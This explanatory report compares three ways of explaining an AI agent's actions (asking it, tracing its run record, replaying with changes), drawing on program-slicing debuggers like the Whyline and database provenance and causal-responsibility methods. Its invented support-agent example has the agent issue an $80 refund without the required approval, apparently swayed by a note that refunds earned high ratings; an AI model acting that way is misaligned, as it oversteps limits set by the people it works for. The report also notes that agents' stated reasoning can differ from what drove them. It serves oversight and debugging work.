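# Explaining an AI agent's actions: tracing the record of its run compared with asking the agent

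## What an agent's run records, and three ways to ask why it acted

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, where it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and answer customers. A run can take hundreds of steps over many hours, and the agent may do something that the people responsible for it want explained, such as deleting a file or paying out money. They can ask the agent why it did it. They can also trace the action back through the run's record, much as a programmer traces a wrong value back through a program. Or they can change something in the record, run the agent again from that point and see whether it still does the same thing.

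The answers can conflict, and choosing between them requires testing whether each one names what actually led to the action. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it passes this test and plausible if it merely sounds right to a reader.

### How a run works

The model on its own only turns text into more text. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents, nearly all of them for programming, and describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the surrounding program that assembles the model's input, carries out the actions the model chooses and keeps the transcript. Mini-SWE-Agent's harness is only about 100 lines of Python, with a loop, a prompt template, one tool that runs shell commands, a list of messages, and limits on cost and steps.

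Each pass through the loop begins when the harness sends the model a context, which is all the text the model has when it chooses an action. The first context consists of the operator's instructions and the user's request. The model usually writes some reasoning, also called its chain of thought, and then a tool call, such as a request to look up an order. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the context and sends everything back to the model. An action and its result make up one step.

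Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, put this into notation. The model chooses the action aₜ at step t given a history

Hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

where o₀ is the initial input, each later o is something that came back from outside (a tool result, a retrieved document, a memory), and each a is something the model produced, reasoning text included. Apart from what training built into the model, Hₜ is all it has to go on. The choice also involves chance. As Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out, repeated runs on the same input can differ in their tool calls and reasoning as well as in their final answers.

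The ordered record of one run, called its trajectory, consists of instructions, reasoning text, tool calls, results, memory reads and messages. The trajectories of agents that fix reported bugs in software projects often exceed 40 steps, according to Huo and colleagues, and a long task can pass 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

### An invented example

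In a made-up example, a shop uses an AI agent for customer support. The agent's instructions include a rule that refunds over $50 need approval. A customer asks only where order 118 is.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up order 118 | An $80 kettle, six days late |
| 2 | Reads its stored memory | A note that past refunds earned five-star ratings |
| 3 | Searches the shop's policies | An outdated page that allows refunds on late orders |
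| 4 | Writes "the order is late and policy allows a refund" | Nothing (this is reasoning text) |
| 5 | Refunds $80 | Confirmation of the payment |
| 6 | Tells the customer | Nothing |

We need to explain why the agent refunded the kettle and why it did not ask for approval. The refund is an event in the trajectory, and the delay, the ratings note, the policy page and the sentence in step 4 could each explain it. They all came before the refund, but that is not enough to show that any of them led to it. The missing approval request is harder to explain because it is something that never happened. The approval rule was in the context the whole time, and no line of the record shows a decision to ignore it.

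### What the record leaves out

Even a complete trajectory contains only the model's input and output text. It omits the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes in between, and the training that shaped the model. If training had given the support agent's model a general tendency to please customers, that tendency would influence every step without appearing in the record. The trajectory also shows which action the agent took but not how likely the alternatives were, so a refund that the model would choose 99 times in 100 looks the same as one it would choose one time in three.

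Much of the reasoning text is often missing as well. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its documentation for Claude developers, says that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, and on recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 they get an empty field unless they ask for that summary. The conversation also includes the full reasoning in encrypted form, which developers can store and send back but not read. On several of these models, a request to repeat the internal reasoning in the reply may be refused. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes much the same arrangement for its own models, with hidden reasoning, an optional summary and encrypted blocks to pass along. Some harnesses discard reasoning themselves. Barbaste and colleagues found that Google's Gemini CLI leaves it out of the saved history so that it does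 not interfere with caching.

So the sentence in step 4 might be what the model wrote before it acted or another model's paraphrase of several paragraphs, or it might be missing from the log. A paraphrase could easily drop a passing mention of five-star ratings. Operators who run a model on their own machines can avoid this problem by saving everything the model writes.

### What compaction and memory do to a long run

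A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a run approaches that limit, most harnesses use compaction, which "replaces the older turns of a conversation with a summary" (Anthropic, *Compaction overview*), and the model continues from the summary. In the versions used by *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a test of coding agents on long projects, Anthropic's Claude Code compacted at about 160,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window, and OpenAI's Codex CLI at about 245,000 of 272,000. *Automatic Context Compaction* (Navid, 2025) demonstrates the technique on a customer-service workflow.

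*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that summarising removes 90 to 99 percent of the tokens, and that the model would not necessarily keep the same details twice. Details that look incidental when the summary is written may matter later, which is why, as *Slipstream* (2026) notes, older rules such as "drop the oldest messages" worked badly on long tasks. A summary based on meaning should do better than those rules, but the model still has to predict which details the rest of the run will need. In a very long run, it makes these predictions repeatedly, working from earlier summaries. As *RECAP* (2026) describes, the second compaction summarises the first summary plus the steps since then, the third summarises the second, and so on. If the first summary omits a detail, the agent can recover it only by looking it up again.

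In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much compressing a run's history hurts an agent's performance. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in three tries out of three, cut off a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and had one of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. A fixed agent then had to finish the task from the summary. It succeeded 56.7 percent of the time on average, and 68.5 percent with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. Some of that drop is probably because the test was strict. The agent got only as many further actions as the original run had needed, so a slightly slower finish counted as a failure.

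The kinds of error matter more than the totals for explaining an action. When summaries left things out, the agent tended to repeat work it had already done. Other summaries presented an unsettled hypothesis as established, which happened in 57 percent of the failed runs that stopped early. If the support agent's context had filled up between steps 3 and 4, a summary might have turned "an old policy page allows refunds on late orders" into "policy: refund late orders". The agent would then have acted on the second version, which omits the page's age, a detail that might have made it hesitate.

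Chen and colleagues also found that the agent did worse on web research when the cut came later (success fell from 52.9 percent after an early cut to 34.6 percent after a late one) but better on programming (success rose from 64.0 to 86.1 percent). They explain that progress on programming is saved in files on disk, while research findings are mostly in the context. Similarly, in the refund example, the payment system still shows after a compaction that $80 went out, but the ratings note and the policy page stay in the agent's context only if the summary mentions them.

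Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), who have a stake because they propose a rival method in *Beyond Compaction*, object that summaries collapse the chain from tool output to decision to action into a narrative, "erasing the provenance". They also observe that nobody can detect a summary's errors from the summary alone. That seems right whatever the merits of their own method, since spotting an omission requires the original. An overseer therefore needs both the full log from before each compaction and the summary that replaced it, because the agent worked from the summary afterwards. But the summary is not always readable. OpenAI, for example, returns the compacted history as an encrypted item that its documentation calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable".

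The log can differ from the model's context even without a summary. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a service that replaces old tool results with placeholders before the text reaches the model, while the developer's copy of the conversation stays complete. By default, clearing starts above 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses. Someone who reads the developer's copy a hundred steps later sees the full policy page and may well conclude that it caused an action the model took when its context contained only a placeholder. The service reports how much it cleared from each request, so a harness that saves those reports can reconstruct what the model saw.

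Stored memory, by contrast, carries text past the end of a context. The agent writes notes to files and reads them back later, sometimes in a different run. Compaction and memory are often used together. In Inspect, the software that UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute) publishes for testing models, the harness can warn the model to write what it needs into memory before a compaction. Because notes can carry over between runs, explaining an action can require records from earlier runs. The trajectory for order 118 shows the agent reading the note about five-star ratings, but how the note got there would be recorded in an earlier trajectory, if anyone kept it.

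### Why ask when nothing failed

Most work on agent logs starts from a failure, such as a crash or a wrong answer, and looks for the step that caused it. There is no obvious failure in the kettle refund, since no tool returned an error and the customer is probably happy. Qian and colleagues wrote their paper about cases like this. The kettle example is invented, but it is based on one of their illustrations, in which a customer asks about a delayed shipment and the agent issues a refund because of a memory that past refunds had scored well. This report adds the approval rule, the outdated page and the misleadingly tidy sentence in step 4.

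The shop needs to know why the agent acted because different causes call for different repairs. If the policy page led to the refund, the shop should take the page down. If the ratings note did, taking the page down changes little, and the agent will keep refunding customers who wanted a delivery date. If the agent would have made the refund without seeing either text, the problem is in the instructions or the model. The shop cannot use the outcome of this one run to tell these cases apart.

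Older methods for explaining AI do not transfer easily to agents. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these methods, which score how much each input feature contributed to a single prediction, with what an agent requires. People want to know why an agent picked a particular tool, dropped a plan or never recovered from an early mistake, and the answer may lie dozens of steps back.

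### Three kinds of answer

A stated reason is any account the agent gives of why it acted. The sentence in step 4, written before the refund, is one. The shop could get another by asking the agent afterwards. Stated reasons take almost no effort to get and are easy to read, and most people would try them first. Chaduvula and colleagues warn that reasoning text is self-reported and can differ from what drove the behaviour, and they recommend linking each stated intention to the logged action and result that go with it. An explanation given afterwards is also less reliable because the model generates it as new output from whatever the context holds by then, and a compaction may have removed the relevant text.

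Provenance is a record of what a result was derived from and by which operations. In step 5, the agent refunded $80 on order 118, and both values trace back to the lookup in step 1. Software can store such links as a graph, and following them backwards finds everything the refund depended on, as far as the record shows. The harness writes this record during the run, so it does not rely on the agent's account of itself. Provenance is harder to trace through a language model than through a database query, where anyone can read how the inputs are used. The model takes in its whole context at once, so a log showing that the ratings note was in the context doesn't show whether the note made any difference. Provenance helps even less with the approval question, because the run contains no request for approval to trace back from.

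Intervention means changing one part of the record or the run, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the action changes. To test the ratings note, the shop would restore the run to the point just before step 4, delete the note from the context, and let the agent continue. Restoring an earlier point and continuing from it is called replay. The agent's choices involve chance, so one replay proves little. The shop would need to run many replays with the note and many without, and compare how often the agent pays out. Of the three methods, intervention comes closest to showing what the overseer wants to know, but it takes the most work. It requires a saved copy of the run's state, access to the same model, and a dummy payment system to keep the replays from paying out a real $80 each time.

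Hidden reasoning also complicates replays. For some accounts and models, Anthropic now returns an error when a developer changes any text before an earlier block of encrypted reasoning. The developer can avoid the error by dropping the block, but then the replay lacks both the note and the reasoning, and a change in the agent's behaviour could come from either omission.

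## Why and why-not questions in program debugging

The shop's two questions about the kettle, why the agent paid and why it didn't ask for approval, have the same form as the questions programmers ask when ordinary software misbehaves. *Designing the Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2004) presents a tool for answering such questions. The Whyline records a program's run and gives the user a menu of questions about it, such as "why did this line turn black?" or "why didn't a window appear?" Ko and Myers called this approach interrogative debugging. They first built the Whyline for Alice, a teaching language for 3D animation, and later for Java, which professionals use.

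### Wrong guesses and missing events

A conventional debugger pauses a program at a line the programmer has chosen, called a breakpoint, and shows the values of the variables there. To choose the line, the programmer has to guess the cause of the problem. Ko and Myers, in *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output* (2010), say that almost 90 percent of first guesses are wrong.

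That figure comes from *An Exploratory Study of How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Relevant Information* (2006), by Ko, Myers and colleagues. They recorded the screens of ten experienced Java programmers who spent 70 minutes fixing and extending a small drawing program they had never seen before. The experiment measured searches, and on average 88 percent of a programmer's searches turned up nothing of use later in the task. Each programmer spent about 25 minutes reading irrelevant code. The names in the code often misled them. Eight of the nine who worked on one fault noticed that part of the canvas stayed unpainted, searched for "paint", and found an unrelated method with that word in its name.

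Many of the questions also concern things that never happened. When Ko and Myers watched novices and experts use Alice, 68 percent of their questions began with "why didn't". A breakpoint is little help with these, because the program never pauses at a line that never runs. The programmer can confirm that the line was skipped but doesn't learn why.

### Tracing a value backwards

The Whyline uses program slicing to produce its answers. Mark Weiser introduced slicing in 1979 and set it out in *Program Slicing* (1984). *A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques* (Tip, 1994) defines a slice as the parts of a program that affect, or could affect, the values computed at a chosen point. Slicing finds these parts by following data dependencies and control dependencies. A line has a data dependency on an earlier line if it uses a variable that the earlier line set and that nothing has set again in between.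 It has a control dependency on a condition if the condition decides whether the line runs.

A five-line program shows both:

```
1  days_late = read_input()
2  refund = 0
3  if days_late > 5:
4      refund = 80
5  print(refund)
```

Suppose the input is 6, so the program prints 80. To find out why, we start at line 5, which uses `refund`. Line 4 set that variable last, so we follow the data dependency to line 4. Line 4 ran because the test on line 3 was true, which is a control dependency. The test used `days_late`, which line 1 set. Line 1 depends on nothing earlier, so the search stops. The backward slice is lines 1, 3, 4 and 5. Line 2 also ran, but the slice excludes it because line 4 overwrote its value before anything used it.

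This is a dynamic slice, which includes only the dependencies that arose in one run. A static slice has to cover every possible input, so it would also include line 2. The difference matters more in larger programs. Agrawal and Horgan (1990), in *Dynamic Program Slicing*, give a short example in which the static slice has six statements and the dynamic slice three, and they point out that a static slice can be nearly as large as the whole program. They also show that when a loop runs a line many times, the slicer must treat each execution as a separate item, or it will mix up what different passes through the loop depended on. As a result, the dependency graph keeps growing for as long as the program runs.

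Now suppose the input is 2, so the program prints 0. Line 2 set `refund` last, and line 2 depends on nothing, so the dynamic slice contains line 2 and the print statement. The slice correctly identifies where the 0 came from, but someone who expected $80 wants to know about the test on line 3, which the slice leaves out. Line 4 did not run, so following links backwards from the printed value can't lead to it. Agrawal and Horgan acknowledge in a footnote that a bug may be the absence of something from the slice, and that the programmer has to notice the gap.

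### How the Java Whyline answers a question

The main example for the Java version is the drawing program of about 500 lines of code from the 2006 experiment. Three sliders set the red, green and blue parts of the brush colour, but strokes come out in the wrong colour. Programmers with ordinary tools took a median of 10 minutes to find the cause. Most searched the code for "color" and got 62 matches in nine files.

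With the Whyline, the user starts the drawing program and makes a stroke so that the fault appears. As Java loads each part of the program, the Whyline inserts extra instructions that write to a log whenever the program sets a variable, calls a method or takes one branch of a condition. The log has 55 kinds of entry, many of which include the value involved, and serial numbers keep the entries in order. The Whyline also saves the source code and some parts of the program that the run referred to but never loaded, because it needs these later to answer questions about things that did not happen.

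After the user quits the drawing program, the Whyline uses the logged drawing commands to rebuild the picture at each moment. The user goes back to when the stroke appeared and clicks on the stroke. The user doesn't have to guess which code is relevant, because the stroke is visibly wrong.

Clicking on a stroke opens a menu with a "why did" question for each property of the drawing command that produced it, such as colour or position. The Whyline also traces the command's inputs back to the stored variables that affected them, and offers questions about why each variable has its value or why it didn't change after the chosen moment. Others are about why a method didn't run. A separate list covers output that the programmer can't click on, such as a window that never opened. To keep the menu short, the Whyline leaves out questions about code that the programmer neither wrote nor referred to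 directly.

The Whyline lets users ask why a variable didn't change, but not why it didn't equal a specific value, such as 6.08, because an answer could involve too many possible reasons. Users also can't start from an input and ask why it had no effect. Even a simple mouse movement has many effects inside a program, and the Whyline cannot determine which one the user expected.

The answer to a "why did" question is a dynamic slice that the user explores one link at a time. For the stroke, the Whyline first highlights the colour that the drawing command used and offers a follow-up question for each thing that colour depended on. One of these questions leads to the line that created the colour from the slider values. There the user can see that the code takes the blue component from the green slider. The Whyline does not mark this line as a mistake, so the user has to recognise the error.

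By default, a follow-up question takes the user to the place where the program computed a value, skipping any calls that only passed it along. Ko and Myers admit that this assumes the program passed the value correctly. If the program fetched the colour from the wrong place, the jump can skip the faulty line, so users can also go through the calls one by one.

"Why didn't" questions need a different procedure. The Whyline first checks whether the event did happen, since programmers often misread what they see (a colour can change and then change back). If it did not happen, the Whyline finds the lines of code that could have produced it and works out why each one did not run. The program may never have called the method containing the line, an error may have made it jump past the line, or a condition may have sent it down another branch. If the call or condition itself never ran, the Whyline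 repeats the analysis on that, working back through the program. Applied to the refund program with an input of 2, this procedure would give the explanation missing from the backward slice. It would start from line 4, the only line that sets `refund` to 80. Line 4 did not run because the test on line 3 was false, and the test was false because line 1 read a 2.

A value can also fail to arrive because another one replaced it. *Debugging Reinvented* (Ko and Myers, 2008) gives the example of a text field whose background turned black instead of red. The Whyline compares the route red would have taken to the screen with the route black took. Traced back from the drawing command, both routes pass through the method that sets the background, then split and lead to the separate lines that supply red and black. If the red line ran first, the black one overwrote its value. If the red line never ran,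 the Whyline looks for the reason in the conditions around it, as before.

All of this requires the program's code as well as the log. The log contains only what happened, so the Whyline has to analyse the code to find the line that would have turned the field red. Its answers are only as complete as its analysis of which parts of the program can call which others. If the one call that should have happened is in a part of the program that Java never loaded, the answer may leave it out. Ko and Myers describe "why didn't" answers as a set of potential explanations, from which the programmer has to choose.

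### How well it worked

Ko and Myers evaluated the Whyline three times. *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (2009) describes the most careful test, in which two similar groups of programmers used the same interface, one with the Whyline's questions and the other with breakpoints.

| Version | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, 2004 | 5 with the Whyline, 4 without | Build a Pac-Man game in 90 minutes | Six matched faults diagnosed 7.8 times faster on average; 40 percent more tasks completed |
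| Java, 2008 | 9 with the Whyline, mostly novices; 18 self-described experts without | Find the fault in the colour sliders | Median of 4 minutes with, 10 without |
| Java, 2009 | 10 with the Whyline, 10 with breakpoints | Investigate two real bug reports on a 150,000-line program, 30 minutes each | First bug: 10 succeeded with, 3 without, in half the time. Second bug: 4 with, none without |

The eightfold speed-up with Alice comes from six cases where someone with the Whyline and someone without it ran into the same fault. In one, Pac-Man would not shrink because the program set his size to zero, which Alice ignores. Working this out took 330 seconds without the Whyline and 38 seconds with it. Six pairs is a small sample, and the two groups took part in separate studies. Ko and Myers also kept changing the tool between sessions. The first participant declared that "this thing is useless"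 after wanting to ask a "why didn't" question, which that version did not support.

In the 2008 comparison, the 18 experts came from the earlier experiment, so the groups differed in more than the tool. But most of the differences should have helped the experts, since many had already spent time learning how the program worked. Novices using the Whyline tended to ask aloud why the line was the wrong colour and then pick that question from the menu. More skilled programmers guessed at a cause first and looked for a question that would test the guess. They asked about the colour only when they couldn't find such a question, and they tended to do worse than the novices.

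In the 2009 experiment, programmers using the Whyline were three times as successful and twice as fast on the first bug, which involved removing a checkbox. Summaries usually give these figures for the whole experiment, but the second bug was harder: a drop-down list left out classes that shared a name. More people solved it with the Whyline, but there was no difference in speed. The participants did not know the program and could not test guesses by editing it, as programmers commonly do, so the advantage might be smaller for people working on their own code.

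The 2009 experiment also provides little evidence about "why didn't" questions. No participant asked one about the first bug or more than two about the second. Some of the answers took up to a minute to compute, which frustrated those who asked. The evidence for this half of the method comes mainly from the small Alice study, where 19 of the 24 questions were "why didn't" questions and participants found the Whyline useful for 16 of them.

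In *Big ideas behind the Whyline*, Ko (2018) argues that the tool worked because it let programmers choose which path to follow. Of some 4,500 papers on slicing, Ko counts only three that tested how developers use slicing tools, and all three found the slices too large and too hard to follow. Participants in the Whyline studies worked with slices of more than 50,000 lines, but found the faults after looking at only a few dozen of them. But in the 2009 experiment, the Whyline often led people to the faulty method without helping them understand what was wrong with it, because it had no information about what the program was supposed to do.

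Recording everything slows the program and produces a large log. In one of the 2008 tests, a program that normally took 2 seconds to process a file of 2,810 lines took 17 seconds with recording on. The log contained 35 million events, filled 284 megabytes and took another 47 seconds to load. Ko and Myers considered the method impractical for runs of more than a few minutes or for programs that handle large amounts of data. They were using a laptop with 2 gigabytes of memory. A current machine could record much more, but the log would still grow with nearly everything the program did. Nobody has maintained the original tool. Ko (2016) released its code as an archive and warned that it might need serious work to run again.

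### Four conditions behind the answers

The Whyline can give definite answers because ordinary programs largely meet four conditions.

The dependencies that the Whyline follows are discrete and recorded. Line 5 of the refund program uses one variable, and exactly one earlier line supplied its value, so the Whyline has a single link to follow. If a program calls code that the Whyline did not record, the Whyline cannot follow the dependencies any further, and the programmer has to work out what that code did.

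Execution is deterministic, so the same code given the same values does the same thing every time. A recorded value of 6 therefore fully explains why the test on line 3 came out true. If the test came out true only seven times in ten with the same value, the log would show the 6 and the result, but not why the program took that branch this time. Determinism also helps with recording, because the user has to reproduce the fault. Ko and Myers warn that faults caused by the timing of parallel processes may not reappear while the Whyline is recording.

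People and software can read a program's decision procedure. A condition such as `if days_late > 5` shows what decided the outcome and what would have changed it. The Whyline uses such conditions to explain why a line never ran. Ko and Myers expect less precise answers for languages such as JavaScript, where it is harder to tell from the code which method a call will reach. An AI agent's choice of action comes from the numbers inside the model, so there is no such line of code to read.

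The Whyline can list the possible questions in a menu because it builds them from the variables, methods and fixed values in a program's code, which are limited in number. To test how well such menus cover what people want to ask, Ko and Myers chose nine bug reports at random and looked for a question that matched each one. They found a match for eight. The ninth report was about a program that accepted duplicate labels when it should have raised an error. The program had never had that feature, so there was no obvious question to offer.

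## Data provenance and the explanation of missing answers in databases

Database researchers study the same two questions about queries, which filter and combine stored tables to produce a new one. A user may want to know why a row is in the result or why an expected row is missing. Because queries are much simpler than Java programs, researchers have been able to go further than the Whyline did, by defining what counts as a cause of a row and giving each cause a score.

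### Where, why and how a row got into a result

Suppose a shop keeps complaints in one table and policies in another. The letters are labels for the rows.

| Row | Order | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| t | 201 | late |
| u | 201 | damaged |
| v | 202 | late |
| w | 203 | wrong colour |

| Row | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| x | late | refund |
| y | damaged | refund |
| z | wrong colour | exchange |

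This query lists the orders that qualify for a refund:

```
SELECT DISTINCT c.order_no
FROM complaints c, policies p
WHERE c.problem = p.problem AND p.remedy = 'refund'
```

The database joins the tables by pairing each complaint with the policy for the same problem. It keeps the pairs whose remedy is a refund and outputs their order numbers without duplicates. The result is 201 and 202. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, describe three kinds of provenance for such a result:

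| Provenance | Order 201 | Order 202 |
|---|---|---|
| Where | The order column of t and of u | The order column of v |
| Why | {t, x} and {u, y} | {v, x} |
| How | tx + uy | vx |

Where-provenance identifies the cells from which the query copied values. It includes no policy rows because the query copied nothing from them, even though neither order would be in the result without them.

Why-provenance fills that gap. It consists of the sets of input rows that, in the words of *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (2026), "can be used as a whole" to derive the result. Each set is called a witness. Order 201 has two witnesses because it arrived both late and damaged. Lineage, an older notion, would merge them into the single set {t, u, x, y}, which hides that either pair is enough. The whole database is also enough to produce order 201, so why-provenance counts only sets of rows that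 the query combines to derive the result.

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) introduced how-provenance, which records the structure of each derivation as a polynomial. A product means the query used rows jointly, as in a join. A sum means there were alternative derivations, which arise when the query merges duplicates or takes the union of two tables. For example, tx + uy means "t with x, or u with y".

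In the refund query, the polynomials add little to the witnesses, but they add more when a query uses a row twice. One result in Green and colleagues' paper has the polynomial 2s² + rs, so the query derives it in three ways, two using row s twice and one using r and s together. Another result of the same query has 2r² + rs. A list of contributing rows would be r and s for both, but if r turned out to be unreliable, the first result could still be derived from s alone, while the second could not be derived at all.

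Users can also put values into the polynomials. If each letter stands for the number of copies of a row, the polynomial gives the number of copies of the result. Setting a letter to 0 has the effect of deleting its row. Green and colleagues proved that combining annotations this way obeys the usual laws of queries, such as that the order of a union doesn't matter, exactly when the annotations form a commutative semiring. A commutative semiring has addition and multiplication that follow the familiar rules, but it need not have subtraction. The polynomials have no subtraction, so they do not cover queries with "not" in them.

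Provenance depends on how a query is written as well as what it computes. Cheney and colleagues give the example of a travel site with a table of agencies and a table of tours, both containing the agency's name. Two queries for agencies with boat tours can return identical results, but one copies the name "HarborCruz" from the agencies table and the other from the tours table. Why-provenance can vary too, because a redundant join adds redundant witnesses. The minimal witnesses, those that contain no other witness, are the same for all equivalent queries.

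A database can compute provenance eagerly, by carrying annotations while the query runs, or lazily, by working backwards from the result when someone asks. Eager recording adds time and storage to every query. ProvSQL's *Where-Provenance*, the manual page for an extension to the PostgreSQL database, says the feature is off by default for this reason. Lazy computation adds no work until someone asks for the provenance, but as Cheney and colleagues point out, it fails if the source data is no longer available.

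### Two ways to explain a missing row

Order 203 is not in the result, so it has no derivation to trace. One way to explain its absence is to find the operation that removed it. Methods of this kind, as Diestelkämper, Lee and colleagues (2021) describe them, look for input rows that contain the values the missing row would need, follow those rows through the query, and report the "picky" operator that filters them out. For order 203, that input row is w. The join pairs it with z, and the refund condition then drops the pair because its remedy is an exchange.

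That explanation assumes that the database joins the tables before it applies the condition. If it filters the policies first, it removes z before the join, so w has no match and the join is the picky operator, even though the query and the result are the same. Databases choose the order of operations for speed, so a user should not attach much significance to which of the two operators is picky.

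Naming a single operator may also not be enough. In an example from Diestelkämper and colleagues, New York is missing from a query's result. Making the query unpack a different address field does not bring it back, because no entry for New York has a recent enough year. The condition on the year has to change too, so the explanation has to include both the unpacking and that condition.

Still, finding the operation that blocks a result helps repair queries. *SPARTA* (2026) uses this method to build a benchmark of difficult questions about text and tables. A language model writes a query for each question, adding one condition at a time. If the query returns nothing, the software removes conditions, starting with the latest, until some rows appear. It then picks one of those rows and runs a why-not tool to find which condition blocks it. The model rewrites only that condition. In one case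 it lowered a salary threshold from 800,000 to 600,000.

The other kind of explanation identifies data that would produce the missing row if it were inserted. A policy of refunds for the wrong colour would add order 203 to the result, as would a complaint that order 203 was late or damaged. So would a pair of new rows, such as a complaint that order 203 was lost and a policy of refunds for lost orders. Any other word could replace "lost", so there are infinitely many such pairs. *Explaining Missing Answers to SPJUA Queries* (Herschel and Hernández, 2010) therefore presents algorithms that aim for a finite, and where possible minimal, set of correct explanations.

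Someone who suspects a mistake in the query will want the first kind of explanation, and someone who suspects incomplete data will want the second. Neither suspicion is right for order 203, because the shop exchanges goods that arrive in the wrong colour and the query correctly left the order out. Like the Whyline, both methods lack information about what the result should have been.

### One graph for both questions

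*PUG* (Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic, 2018) treats why a row is present in a query's result and why a row is missing from it as the same kind of question. It builds on an observation by Köhler and colleagues that asking why a row is missing is the same as asking why it is present in the result of the opposite query, which returns every possible row that the first does not. A method that can explain queries containing "not" can therefore explain both presence and absence.

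The example is a table of train connections and a query for pairs of cities that are connected by a route with exactly one change but have no direct train. One result is New York to Seattle. In the provenance graph, the node for this result links to a node for each way of satisfying the query, one with a change in Washington DC and one with a change in Chicago. Each of those nodes links to the conditions it had to meet, and each condition links to the row whose presence or absence determines whether it holds. Two conditions hold because the trains for the two legs are in the table, and the third holds because the table has no direct train from New York to Seattle. The result therefore depends partly on a missing row, which a polynomial over existing rows cannot express.

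Seattle to New York is missing from the results. The table mentions four cities, so there are four candidates for the intermediate stop, including Seattle and New York themselves, and the graph shows a failed attempt for each. The attempt through Washington DC fails on both legs, since there is no train from Seattle to Washington DC or from there to New York. The graph leaves out conditions that were met, such as the lack of a direct train, because they did not contribute to the failure.

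A row appears if any one derivation succeeds, so it is missing only if all of them fail. A complete explanation of its absence therefore has to cover every possible derivation, and someone has to decide which ones count as possible. The Whyline's "why didn't" answers have the same structure.

*Efficiently Computing Provenance Graphs for Queries with Negation* (Lee, Köhler and colleagues, 2016) explains why this decision is unavoidable. If any city could be a stop, including cities the table doesn't mention, the explanation would be infinite. The usual solution is to assume that only values in the database or the query exist. Even then, the train query has three variables and four cities, which makes 64 combinations for a toy table. An earlier method built the graph for all of them, whereas Lee and colleagues compute only the part relevant to the user's question.

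Limiting the values to those in the database can still produce nonsense. If the train table had a column for prices, the method would try prices as places to change trains. Lee and colleagues therefore let users specify which values make sense in each column. The Whyline's users didn't have to specify a comparable limit, because only lines in the program's code could have produced the missing event.

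### Causes when either row would have been enough

Provenance shows which rows contributed to a result but does not directly show which ones mattered. Lawyers often use the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a standard example of how the test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but if Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later. The but-for test therefore implies that Suzy's throw did not cause the bottle to shatter.

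In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl relax the test so that an event can be a cause if the outcome depends on it under some changed circumstances, which they call a contingency. If Billy does not throw, the bottle shatters only if Suzy does, so Suzy's throw is a cause. This change could also make Billy's throw a cause, so their definition excludes contingencies that interfere with what actually happened. If we remove Suzy's throw to test Billy's, Billy's rock hits the bottle, which it never actually did. If we hold fixed the fact that his rock didn't hit the bottle, his throw makes no difference.

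Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, adapt this account to databases. The user first decides which rows are open to question and which to treat as fixed. A row is a counterfactual cause of a result if deleting it removes the result, which is the but-for test. A contingency set for a row is a set of other rows that are open to question, chosen so that the result survives when we delete the set but disappears when we then delete the row too. A row is an actual cause if it has a contingency set, even an empty one. Its responsibility is

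1 / (1 + k)

where k is the size of its smallest contingency set. A row that has none gets 0.

We can work this out for the refund query with the polynomials. We treat every row as a possible cause and write 0 for a deleted row and 1 for the rest. Order 202 has one derivation, vx, which equals 1 · 1 = 1. Deleting v makes it 0 · 1 = 0, so the order drops out of the result and row v is a counterfactual cause. Its smallest contingency set is empty, so its responsibility is 1 / (1 + 0) = 1. The same is true of x.

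Order 201 has two derivations, written tx + uy, which equals 2 when every row is present. Deleting t leaves 0 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 1, so order 201 is still in the result. Deleting only u, x or y also leaves 1. By the but-for test, then, no row caused order 201 to be in the result, which can't be right. If we delete u first, tx alone keeps the order in the result, and deleting t then removes it. So {u} is a contingency set for t, k is 1, and the responsibility of t is 1/2. By the same reasoning, u, x and y also have responsibility 1/2.

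Each score depends on how many other things would have to change before the row became decisive. It does not measure how strongly the row affects the result, and the four scores are not shares of the credit, since they add up to 2. Chockler and Halpern introduced the measure in *Responsibility and Blame* and illustrate it with elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before one vote could decide the outcome, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6.

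The measure is most useful when a result depends on many rows. Meliou and colleagues queried a film database for the genres of films directed by anyone named Burton, expecting Tim Burton's fantasy and horror. The results also included two genres they didn't expect, Music and Musical, which together depended on 137 rows. For Musical, the top-ranked rows were *Sweeney Todd*, Tim Burton's only musical, and the directors David, Humphrey and Tim Burton, each with a responsibility of 1/3. *Manon Lescaut*, one of several musicals by Humphrey Burton, scored only 1/5. A user can see at once from the top of the ranking that the query had mixed up three people.

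For missing rows, the definitions use insertions instead of deletions. Adding a policy of refunds for the wrong colour would be enough to bring order 203 into the result, so the absence of that policy has a responsibility of 1. Adding a complaint that the order was lost would bring it in only if a policy on lost orders were added too, so each of those two absences has a responsibility of 1/2. The user has to list the candidate rows in advance, which Lee and colleagues object to.

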